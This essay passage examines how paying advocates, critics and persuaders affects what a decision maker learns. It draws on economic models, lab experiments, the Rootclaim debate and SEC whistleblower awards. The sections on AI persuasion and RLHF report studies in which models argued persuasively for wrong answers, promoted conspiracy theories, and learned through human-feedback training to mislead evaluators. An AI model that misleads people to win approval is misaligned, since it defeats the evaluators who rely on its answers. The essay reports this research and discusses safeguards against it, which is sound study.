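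Suppose the foundation hires one investigator and pays him a bonus whenever it abandons the equal split. If he searches on only one side, he earns the bonus 40% of the time. If he searches on both, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second search adds only eight percentage points because it supplies the only finding 24% of the time but cancels the first finding 16% of the time. The bonus therefore has to be 12.5 to cover the second search's cost of 1. He then expects to earn 6 for work that costs him 2.

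With two advocates, the foundation gets a search on each side for 2 instead of 6. Each advocate searches on one side and earns a bonus only if the whole grant goes to that side. This happens 24% of the time, when his search succeeds and his opponent's fails. A bonus of 4.17 therefore gives him an expected payment of 1, which just covers his cost.

If a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, an advocate needs a bonus of K ÷ [x(1 − x)], and the lone investigator needs K ÷ [x(1 − 2x)] to do both searches. When x reaches 50%, the second search is as likely to cancel a finding as to supply one, and no bonus will get the investigator to do both. At 40%, a bonus of 12.5 times K works only if he must commit to both searches before seeing any results, because if he can stop after a success, he will, however large the bonus.

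He would be more willing to search on both sides if he could hide findings, because he could then report only one of two that conflict. A bonus of 4.17 would be enough to get him to do so, at an average cost of 2.67. But 16% of the time he would find evidence for both programmes and hide one finding, so the foundation would give all the money to one programme when it should have split it.

Advocates can hide evidence too. A's advocate may find evidence for B and not report it. If B's advocate then finds nothing, the foundation splits the money when B deserved all of it. Tirole therefore expects opposed advocates to keep the status quo too often, and a lone investigator to overturn it too often.

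If the foundation could pay for the evidence itself, a single investigator would search on both sides for 2.5 per finding, and the expected cost would again be 2. Advocates are therefore most useful when a question is too open-ended for a bounty. Hiring people who already care about the result may save more money. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the model to contracts that pay for information, concludes that partisans cost less than impartial agents, especially when each argues for one side.

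### Letting one advocate go first

Many real advocates take turns. For example, a finance ministry looks for cuts only after a spending ministry submits its budget. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains this by adding time to the model.

Suppose both advocates can work for two months, and A's advocate finds something in the first month. B's advocate can now do no better than restore the equal split. If the foundation pays him nothing for an equal split, he gives up. To keep him working, it has to pay something for that outcome, but then it also rewards advocates who found nothing because they never looked.

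Suppose there is an 80% chance that evidence for a given side exists, and that a month's search finds existing evidence half the time. The first month's search succeeds 40% of the time, as before. If it fails, the evidence is less likely to exist, so a second month's search succeeds only a third of the time. To keep both advocates searching throughout, the foundation has to pay each of them 3 for an equal split and 6 for a win. Each expects to earn 3 for work that costs 1.6 on average.

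If the advocates take turns, the foundation can set the second one's bonus after seeing what the first one found. The second advocate then earns his bonus only if his own search succeeds. He earns it by restoring the equal split if the first found evidence, or by winning outright if the first found nothing.

| Arrangement | Total expected pay | Chance of finding evidence for each side | Time needed |
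|---|---|---|---|
| Both search at once, for two months | 6.0 | 60% | 2 months |
| They take turns, one month each | 2.0 | 40% | 2 months |
| They take turns, two months each | 3.6 | 60% | 4 months |

Beniers and colleagues show that if the foundation offered a new contract after the first month, both advocates would put off working until the better offer arrived. The foundation therefore couldn't use a new contract to get the speed of the first arrangement at the price of the third. Hiring a third person to continue the losing side's search would avoid the problem.

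Taking turns has a simpler advantage when the decision maker already leans one way, because the second advocate may not be needed. Beniers and colleagues describe an earlier model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which a firm prefers to expand its existing production. The firm lets the sales department make the case for a new product first, and the production department has to respond only if that case is good. A foundation that plans to fund B could similarly ask a critic of B to go first and hire a defender only if the critic finds something. If a search succeeds 40% of the time, the foundation would pay for 1.4 searches on average instead of 2.

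### When competition brings out the evidence

Sometimes the parties already hold the evidence and only need to disclose it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when competition would make such parties disclose all their verifiable evidence. A judge who knows what each party wants and what it might be hiding may not need competition, because she can infer that withheld evidence would hurt the party withholding it. A less sophisticated judge needs competition, which is enough only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

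*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) makes the condition precise by requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it. Two advocates who want opposite answers to a yes-or-no question meet this condition. Two manufacturers whose products share a hidden defect don't, because neither wants the defect revealed, however fiercely they compete for customers. The result also requires that the parties know the truth, can prove it cheaply, and find it practically impossible to fake evidence. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) notes that a judge can always choose correctly by listening to well-informed opponents if misreporting is prohibitively expensive.

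Gentzkow and Kamenica ask what happens when the parties don't yet know the truth and must decide what to test. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, while the other half will buy a drug only if it has a better than even chance of working for them. Each company can offer a free test that shows which patients its drug will help.

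If neither company offers a test, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%, because cautious patients start buying. But a company that offers a test alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, since most patients learn that the tested drug won't work for them. Each company does better without a test whatever the other does, so neither offers one and patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximize their joint sales, both would offer tests.

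But if each company can also test its rival's drug, both want to expose the other's failures, and patients can learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition can never leave people less informed than collusion would in a *Blackwell-connected* setting, where each party can produce alone any more informative result that the parties could produce together. This gives the foundation a reason to let A's advocate examine B's data as well as A's. The proof assumes that tests are free and public, that the parties choose them simultaneously and without private knowledge, and that nobody can obscure a rival's results with useless material.

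Parties who want exactly opposite things don't need such complete access to each other's tests. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, consider rivals who commission independent studies, such as lobbyists on either side of a climate bill. Either lobbyist can always commission a study that settles the question, so neither will accept a result worse for him than full disclosure. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than full disclosure either. The decision maker almost always learns the truth, but may not if the lobbyists have only a few kinds of study to choose from.

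### Why a second expert may reduce what the judge learns

In the models behind these results on competition, the parties don't pay for research. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) include that cost in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. They find that adding an expert can leave the judge worse off, even if the new expert is on the opposite side.

Suppose, for example, that an expert who favors B can pay for research that, if it goes well, will justify an 80% credence in B. If he shows the foundation this evidence, he expects its credence to average 80% after it has heard from everyone else, because on average honest evidence neither raises nor lowers a correct credence. If he has nothing to show, the foundation suspects that he is hiding something, and its credence falls to 40%. Favorable evidence is therefore worth 40 percentage points to him.

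A second expert, whose report will be right 80% of the time, would partly correct the foundation's mistake if the first expert showed nothing. Given what the first expert's research would have shown, the foundation's credence would then average 54%. His evidence is now worth only 26 points, so he has less reason to pay for it. The second expert is in the same position, so the foundation may get two poorly researched reports instead of one good one.

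This conclusion depends on the experts valuing equal changes in the foundation's credence equally, so that a rise from 40% to 50% is worth as much to them as a rise from 70% to 80%. An advocate who cares only about getting B above 57% doesn't meet this condition. The experts in this model also receive no bonus, so the decision maker has to rely on their own interest in the result, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole's decision maker can commit to paying the winner enough to make the search worthwhile.

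The same reasoning applies to experts who already have evidence and must decide whether to disclose it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that the effect of adding a second expert depends on whether it costs more to disclose evidence or to withhold it. If preparing the evidence costs the first expert the equivalent of 30 points, he will disclose it when he is alone and would gain 40, but not when a second expert reduces that gain to 26.

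A penalty for hiding evidence reverses the effect. Suppose the expert has bad news that would put the foundation's credence at 30%, while silence would leave it at 40%. Hiding the news gains him 10 points when he is alone, but only 6.5 when a second expert can correct the foundation, so a penalty worth 8 points will make him disclose only if there is a second expert. In 2015 American regulators fined Honda $70m for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A decision maker who wants several advocates should probably pay their costs of presenting evidence and penalize them if she later catches them hiding any.

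### Laboratory trials of the two procedures

Legal scholars call a procedure *adversarial* if the parties gather and present the evidence, and *inquisitorial* if the judge does. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argued that the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. In Shin's model, two advocates each get an independent look at the facts, while an investigator gets only one look. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither procedure was always better. They assumed that an adversarial court compares the single best piece of evidence from each party, while a neutral investigator averages everything she finds.

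Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues tested the two procedures in a laboratory in 2000. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled which facts came out, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would discredit him. When his opponent had no idea what it was, the inquisitorial procedure exposed more and led to more accurate decisions. When the opponent had some hint of it, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts.

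That result makes sense, since an advocate can't ask about something he has no reason to suspect. It also suggests that the foundation should give both advocates its full files before they start.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) looked separately at the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. The inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases, although Shin's model implies that adversarial referees should have done better by drawing the right conclusion from a party's silence. The adversarial referees were also more likely to divide the stake equally, much as Tirole expected.

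The adversarial procedure may still help a judge who starts with a strong opinion. In a 1972 experiment, John Thibaut and colleagues had either two opposed people or one person present the facts of a case. The decision makers' initial bias affected their verdicts less when they heard from two people.

In another experiment, *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey had pairs of adversaries spend resources on public evidence to influence a decision maker, over 40 matches. About 15% of choices were mistakes according to their theory. People bought too much evidence (an error rate of 39%) more often than too little (8%), and they hardly improved with practice. As the theory predicted, they bought more when evidence was cheap for them and when it was expensive for their opponent. Unequal budgets therefore distort the contest in two ways, because the poorer side buys less evidence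 and the richer side buys more.

In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model two opposed parties and conclude that cross-examination makes a court's decisions worse without suitable safeguards. The cross-examiner tries to convince the court that the other side has withheld something, and he benefits from succeeding whether or not it has.

### The Rootclaim debate

Most decision makers can't check their verdicts against the right answer, as referees in laboratory experiments can. One of the best-known debates for money was about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes probability estimates on disputed questions and had concluded that a laboratory origin was more likely. It challenged anyone who disagreed to a debate for $100,000. Peter Miller, who had studied the question in his own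 time, accepted and argued that people had caught the virus from animals.

Each side staked $100,000. They agreed on two judges, the microbiologist Will Van Treuren and the applied mathematician Eric Stansifer, and debated on video for about 15 hours over three sessions. In February 2024 both judges decided in Miller's favor.

Rootclaim accepted that it had lost the bet but not that it was wrong. It objected that live debate rewards whoever can recall more details on the spot, and that the judges had made mistakes in weighing the probabilities. Its critics objected that Rootclaim reaches its estimates by multiplying together many subjective judgments, so a few bad ones can produce a very confident wrong answer.

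Rootclaim had agreed to the format and the judges, but its complaint about the format has some merit. Both judges heard the same performance, so their decisions are not two independent tests of the question. The verdict is modest evidence for a natural origin, and better evidence that Miller made the stronger case.

The stakes attracted a well-prepared opponent, which many public challenges fail to do. But they exclude most people who know the subject. Someone 75% sure of winning could expect to gain $50,000 on average, before counting months of preparation, and would have a one in four chance of losing $100,000.

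### Betting on what the judge would conclude

Few judges can spare 15 hours for every disagreement. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed in 2014 that the two parties should first bet on what the judge would conclude if she heard the whole argument. She would hear it only if their bets paid for her time.

Suppose the advocates for A and B will each bet on themselves at 2:1, risking $200 to win $100. The judge accepts both bets. The loser pays her $200, she pays the winner $100, and she keeps $100 whichever side she favors. Each advocate must think his chance of winning is about two in three or higher, and they can't both be right.

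If hearing the argument would take ten hours and the judge values her time at $50 an hour, $100 isn't enough to cover her time. She raises the stakes until each advocate is risking $1,000 to win $500. If both accept, she hears the argument and keeps $500. If one declines, she adjusts the odds until the two sides roughly agree. If they settle at 3:1 in B's favor, she learns that she would have a 75% chance of siding with B, without having to hear the argument.

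The stakes have to be large, because an advocate who cares about the decision will accept losing a few cents on a bad bet to influence it. Larger stakes also encourage the advocates to talk to each other. If both think they have a 60% chance of winning, the judge will profit from their disagreement, so they would do better to consult an expert or do more research until they agree.

The larger saving comes from applying the same rule to each step of the argument. For example, if the advocates summarise a study differently, they bet on which summary the judge would find more helpful, and she investigates only if the gap between their odds pays for it. Any claim made during that investigation can lead to another bet.

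Christiano's example is a dispute over the number of trees in North America. If one side lies about the total, it must also lie about Canada, the United States or Mexico. The other side picks the false figure and asks for it in smaller parts, and they repeat this until they are arguing about one hill, where the judge can count the trees. North America covers more than two billion hectares, but halving it about 31 times leaves a single hectare. The judge can catch the lie without checking the rest of the continent, and an advocate who expects this won't bet much on the lie.

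She has to interpret each claim as she would have understood it before the argument began. Otherwise an advocate could make a misleading statement and then win the bet by revealing that he had meant one of its words in a technical sense.

Christiano also suggests replacing the dollars with points that represent minutes of the judge's attention. Each side starts with a fixed supply and can make no more claims once it runs out. The stake on each of N similar claims should be at most about 1/√N of the total supply, so that luck doesn't decide the result. With 100 claims and 600 minutes, the stake on each claim should be at most about 60 minutes.

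He left many details open, including how the judge would know in advance how long a dispute would take to settle. He expected the scheme to work best for people who often argue about similar topics. Catching a liar is easier than settling an honest disagreement. Two tree experts with different data may both be right to think they have a good chance of winning, and breaking the question into parts may not reveal any false step.

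The odds also predict only the judge's opinion. If a misleading argument for B would still persuade her after a full hearing, informed advocates will bet on B, and she will fund B without having heard the argument.

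## When paying for persuasion does not buy truth

Argument prizes, advocates' bonuses and Christiano's bets all pay for what the judge ends up believing. A contributor earns the same for a good argument as for a bad one that the judge finds equally convincing. That does little harm if the judge can check the arguments, because the bad ones will fail. If she can't, contributors will supply whichever kind earns them more for their time.

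Suppose a sound critique of programme B takes 100 hours to write and has a 60% chance of persuading the foundation. A slick but mistaken critique takes 10 hours and has a 20% chance. With a $50,000 prize, the sound critique earns $300 an hour on average and the mistaken one $1,000. A bigger prize raises both figures in proportion. The foundation would have to cut the mistaken critique's chance of success below 6% to make the sound one pay better.

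### How a truthful report can be worth nothing

A contributor who never lies or hides results can still exploit a judge who reasons perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions in a setting where 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants only to decide each case correctly, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works.

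The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants.

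The judge gets 70 of the 100 cases right, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody, so the investigation's value of information to her is zero. It still doubles the prosecutor's convictions compared with revealing the full truth.

A calibrated judge's credence can't rise or fall on average, which limits this trick. If she starts at credence p and acts at a threshold t, the persuader can get her to act with probability at most p/t. The foundation starts with a 30% credence that B's evidence is unsound, and switches to A if that credence reaches 42.9%. A critic paid for a switch could choose a test that fails every unsound study and four in seven sound ones. The foundation would then switch 70% of the time and gain nothing on average.

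The foundation can protect itself by choosing the test or by demanding more proof. If the judge could commit to convicting only when the chance of guilt is at least 90%, the prosecutor's best investigation would convict the 30 guilty defendants and about 3 innocent ones, and the judge would be right about 97% of the time. But she would have to keep that commitment and acquit when a result put the chance of guilt at 60%, and the prosecutor would need tests precise enough to establish a 90% chance.

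### Persuaders assigned to right and wrong answers

Real judges also make mistakes in reasoning. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a persuader can help or hurt them. The researchers recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom took a ten-question quiz for money, with questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone. Others discussed each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, or a person who earned money for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

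| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer | Average if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

The paid human persuaders did quiz takers as much harm as good. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and its wrong answers hurt quiz takers slightly more than its right ones helped. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14. It also used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", and quiz takers complied more when a persuader used such words. Its advantage began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, as quiz takers caught it arguing for wrong answers.

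AI models are not always more persuasive than humans. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 did significantly better than the earlier human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since tested AI against much stronger human opponents, elite debaters who included four world champions.

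### Persuading with facts

The best evidence on what makes AI arguments persuasive comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 19 AI models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then fact-checked the models' claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive.

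Instructing the models to use facts made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Presumably it kept making claims after it had used up its good evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried something much like an argument prize. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. They estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

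But the false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. People were responding to the quantity of information, most of which was true.

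A newer experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), found even fewer errors. An automated check rated 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive, although its accuracy was about the same in every version of the experiment. A judge who learns that a contributor has a financial interest may therefore discount good evidence along with bad.

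True facts can also support a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of these theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against the theory. It raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The difference in size between these effects could easily be chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it.

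The truth's one advantage was that it produced large shifts more often. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A prize that pays only for large shifts, as the Future Fund's did, may therefore favor sound arguments a little more than a prize that pays for small shifts.

### Training AI on human approval

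AI developers have used a scheme like this on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The reward depends on what people approve of, which may differ from what is correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models with human feedback teaches them to fool people. They gave evaluators three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Training barely improved the answers, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For computer programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test, the share rose from 30% to 48%. Some of the faulty programs passed every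 test the evaluators wrote.

These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The model that gave the rewards never saw the passages. Wen and colleagues replied that evaluators in real life also have limited information. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the tests on people, and they accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

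A prize judge who pays for arguments about a study she hasn't read is in much the same position as that reward model, because she can reward only how an argument sounds.

### Safeguards for someone running a scheme

The judge can measure her error rate by mixing the real entries with arguments about *seed questions*, whose answers are already known. Suppose she accepts 80% of the sound seed arguments and 40% of the unsound ones. If 30% of the real entries are sound, then for every 100 real entries she will accept 24 sound ones and 28 unsound ones. An entry that persuades her is therefore more likely to be unsound than sound, so she should have somebody check it before she acts.

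Estimating her error rate takes many seeds. If she accepts 8 of 20 unsound seeds, her true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, and it would take about 100 to narrow that to within 10 points either way. Some seeds should come from people paid to fool her, because entrants will adapt to what she accepts. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the evaluators got worse because the answers had changed.

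Nobody seems to have tested seed questions in an argument prize. The closest evidence is about judging an adviser, and comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, students discussed four questions with an AI model that always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. On a fifth question, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Students who had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation gave in 67% of the time to the model that had always been right, but only 21% of the time to the one that had always been wrong. Students who didn't get that feedback gave in 38% and 48% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

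Questions with known answers, or seeds, can help people learn whom to distrust. But they also led students to trust a model that then talked two thirds of them out of a correct answer. A judge should use seeds to measure her own errors, and be wary of scrutinizing a contributor less because of a good record on them.

The decision maker can also hold back part of the reward until a later check. Suppose a foundation pays $20,000 when an argument persuades it and another $30,000 six months later if an independent reviewer upholds the argument. A sound argument has an 80% chance of persuading the foundation and then a 90% chance of surviving review. An unsound one has chances of 40% and 10%. On average, the sound argument earns $37,600 and the unsound one $9,200. If the foundation instead paid the full $50,000 on being persuaded, they would earn $40,000 and $20,000.

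Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) tested delayed rewards on AI shopping assistants. They trained one assistant on simulated customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and another on their satisfaction after finding out whether the product met their needs. When 200 real people tried the assistants, their immediate ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned what they had bought, the regret rate was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second. This is encouraging, but a reviewer can check whether a television has the right resolution much more easily than whether an argument about AI risk is sound.

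A published rebuttal may also help before the first payment. Costello and colleagues used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims the first had made for each conspiracy, and belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. But participants also learned that the first AI had misled them, which a rebuttal in a real contest could not establish as clearly.

Requiring claims that a third party can verify has more direct support. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when arguing for conspiracies fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against them barely changed. Part of the fall came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the conspiracy as instructed, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it. In the rest, it kept 64% of its effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving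 out their context. A verification rule for human entrants might similarly discourage those with no honest case, but it wouldn't prevent selective quotation.

The foundation could also limit each entry to, say, ten factual claims. This would make checking affordable and stop entrants from winning by sheer volume. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but they didn't test a limit on the number of claims.

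There is no comparable evidence for paying contributors to admit weaknesses. A flat fee per weakness would attract trivial ones. Linking admissions to the delayed payment would probably work better. If the reviewer finds a serious flaw, the contributor would keep the $30,000 only if they had disclosed it and the argument still stands without the flawed step. Otherwise the money would go back to the foundation. Admitting doubt may not make contributors much less persuasive, since Liu and colleagues found no link between cautious words such as "maybe" and whether quiz takers complied.

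### Whether the judge would do better alone

A judge who can't tell good arguments from bad can do worse after hearing arguments than without them. The quiz takers got 70% right alone, but 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers. They had some knowledge, and Claude persuaded them to answer against it.

The reply is more convincing when the judge knows almost nothing. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the last conversation was about a question on which the student had been close to guessing. Students' accuracy fell only slightly after talking to the AI, from 51% to 47%, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where zero means a pure guess. A foundation that has become confident for bad reasons will commit the whole $10m, whereas if it knew it was guessing, it could commission a study or start with a small grant.

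Even a poor judge gains from listening if contributors are right often enough. Based on the quiz figures, listening to Claude would help if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. Experts who enter a contest because they have noticed a real mistake may well be right more often than that. A large prize also attracts people who have no view of their own and will argue for whichever side looks easier to win with.

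## Evidence its holder would rather keep back

A judge can check every claim she hears and still go wrong because someone withheld evidence from her. Programme B's managers may have run a follow-up survey, got bad results and not reported them. According to a well-known economic argument, the judge shouldn't have to force them to disclose the results, because silence looks so bad that anyone with decent evidence will show it.

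### Why silence should give the holder away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose B's survey produces a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The foundation knows the managers have the result. The managers can show it or withhold it, but they can't fake it, and they want the foundation to think as well of B as possible.

If the foundation takes silence to mean an average result, it assumes a score of 50, so managers with scores above 50 do better to disclose them. Those who stay silent then have scores below 50, which average 25. Once the foundation works this out, it assumes that silent managers scored 25, so managers with scores between 25 and 50 disclose theirs too. The assumed score then falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on down to zero. Economists call this *unravelling*. In the end, only managers with the worst possible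 score have no reason to disclose it.

The argument works only if disclosure is free, both sides follow every step of the reasoning, and the foundation is sure that the managers have something to disclose.

### When the holder may have nothing

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people can hide bad evidence when others aren't certain they have any. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that B's managers ran a survey, and managers who didn't run one can't prove it. Managers with bad results can then pretend they didn't run one.

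Let t be the score below which managers hide their results. Out of 100 programmes like B, 50 have no survey, and their average quality is 50. Another t/2 have a survey and hide it, and their average is t/2. A manager who scores exactly t must do equally well by speaking or keeping quiet, so the average quality of all the silent programmes must also be t:

(50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (50 + t/2) = t

The solution is about 41. Managers with scores above 41 disclose, the rest stay silent, and the process stops there. The foundation hears nothing from about 71 programmes in 100 and treats each as if it had scored 41. That is correct on average, but it is too low for the 50 that have no survey and about 21 points too high for the 21 that are hiding one.

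The cut-off falls as the foundation becomes more certain that evidence exists. If the chance of a survey is 90%, managers hide only scores below 24, and if it is 99%, only those below 9. A decision maker can therefore get more disclosure by finding out who has run a test, even if she can't demand the result.

The decision maker also learns less from silence when opposed parties study the same question. Suppose a fact about B is equally likely to be good or bad news, and B's advocate has a 60% chance of discovering which. If only he is looking and he reports nothing, the chance that the news is good drops to 29%, because he would have reported good news. If A's advocate has the same chance of finding out and also reports nothing, the chance that the news is good stays at 50%. Reporting nothing then hurts B's case less, which gives B's advocate less reason to search.

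*A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026) models lobbying using this effect. The lobby groups in the model would all prefer to share topics, which would put less pressure on each of them, but they end up specialising and working harder. The foundation could create the same pressure by making a named person responsible for each question. It would still want a rival somewhere, because a lone advocate who finds bad news will hide it.

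### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had shown. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unravelling stopped partway.

Senders withheld evidence largely because many receivers, without repeated feedback, weren't suspicious enough of silence. Withholding was a sensible response, since the senders' guesses about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those guesses.

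A partly gullible audience is enough to stop the unravelling. In the earlier case, where everyone knows that B's managers have a result, suppose half of all judges read silence as 50 and the other half reason correctly. Managers then hide any score below 33. The careful judges correctly read silence as 17, while the others overrate the programmes with hidden scores by 33 points on average.

Feedback might cure this, but a foundation that runs one prize a year gets very little. It seldom learns what a silent entrant knew.

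### Withholding that the payment causes

In the cases so far, the holder has kept quiet to protect a conclusion he likes. The way the foundation pays may also lead a contributor to hold evidence back, even if he doesn't care whether the foundation funds A or B.

If the prize is for changing the decision, a critic who finds one error that undermines the case for B and another that restores it will report only the first. A bounty that pays for errors in either direction removes his reason to hide the second, but if it pays each person only once per round, he'll save the second error for the next round.

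A contributor may also wait for a higher price. If he expects a $20,000 bounty to rise to $30,000 in six months, he gains on average by waiting as long as the chance that somebody else reports the fault first is below one in three. Delay can be profitable even when the rates are fixed, if they depend on severity. Ethereum's bounty, for example, excludes faults that don't affect the live network, so someone who spots a flaw in a planned upgrade may have a reason not to report it until the upgrade has gone live.

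The critic may find another buyer for his evidence. Learning of the coding error, which moves the foundation from B to A, is worth about $0.23m to the foundation, but the people who run B stand to lose a $10m grant. They could pay the critic several times what the evidence is worth to the foundation and still be far better off than if they lost the grant. The foundation can't sensibly offer a prize large enough to outbid them, so it needs another way to stop the sale, such as a contract with the critic or a condition of B's grant.

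A critic who has found enough to win may also stop looking. He has no reason to keep checking whether the problem is as bad as it seems, since anything more he learns can only lose him the prize. This is the hardest kind of withholding to punish, because he has taken care not to learn the evidence and so, strictly speaking, isn't hiding it. It is easier to prevent, by agreeing on a list of checks in advance and paying only when he has finished them.

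### When disclosure hurts the holder's employer

The person who knows about a problem often works for the organisation that would suffer if it became public. She risks her job and perhaps her career by reporting it, and a prize of the usual size won't cover that.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the best-known attempt to pay such people enough. Under a 2010 law, it gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a case if the penalties exceed $1m. They must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case. The awards come from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties.

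The SEC paid more than $2.2bn to 444 people between 2011 and September 2024. It paid another $60m to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports a further $88m in fiscal year 2026 up to August, which brings the total to more than $2.3bn.

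The awards are very uneven. Three people received nearly 90% of the $88m, and 14 received less than $500,000 each. They are also uncertain. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and issued final denials to 275, so about one claimant in seven succeeded. One successful claimant had identified witnesses and documents and saved the staff a lot of time, but received nothing because the SEC hadn't collected any money in the case.

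Suppose an insider expects reporting to cost her $1.5m in lost earnings (an invented figure) and has a one in seven chance of an award. She needs an award of about $10.5m to break even. If the award is 20% of the penalties, the penalties must be more than $50m. For most frauds the award alone won't persuade her, and she'll report only if she has another motive, such as anger or conscience.

Paying a percentage of the penalty has another drawback. Because fraud usually grows, an insider who waits a year might report a bigger case and earn a bigger award. The SEC therefore reduces awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. It reduced four others because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It doesn't exclude such people entirely, which makes sense, because those who helped with a fraud often know the most about it.

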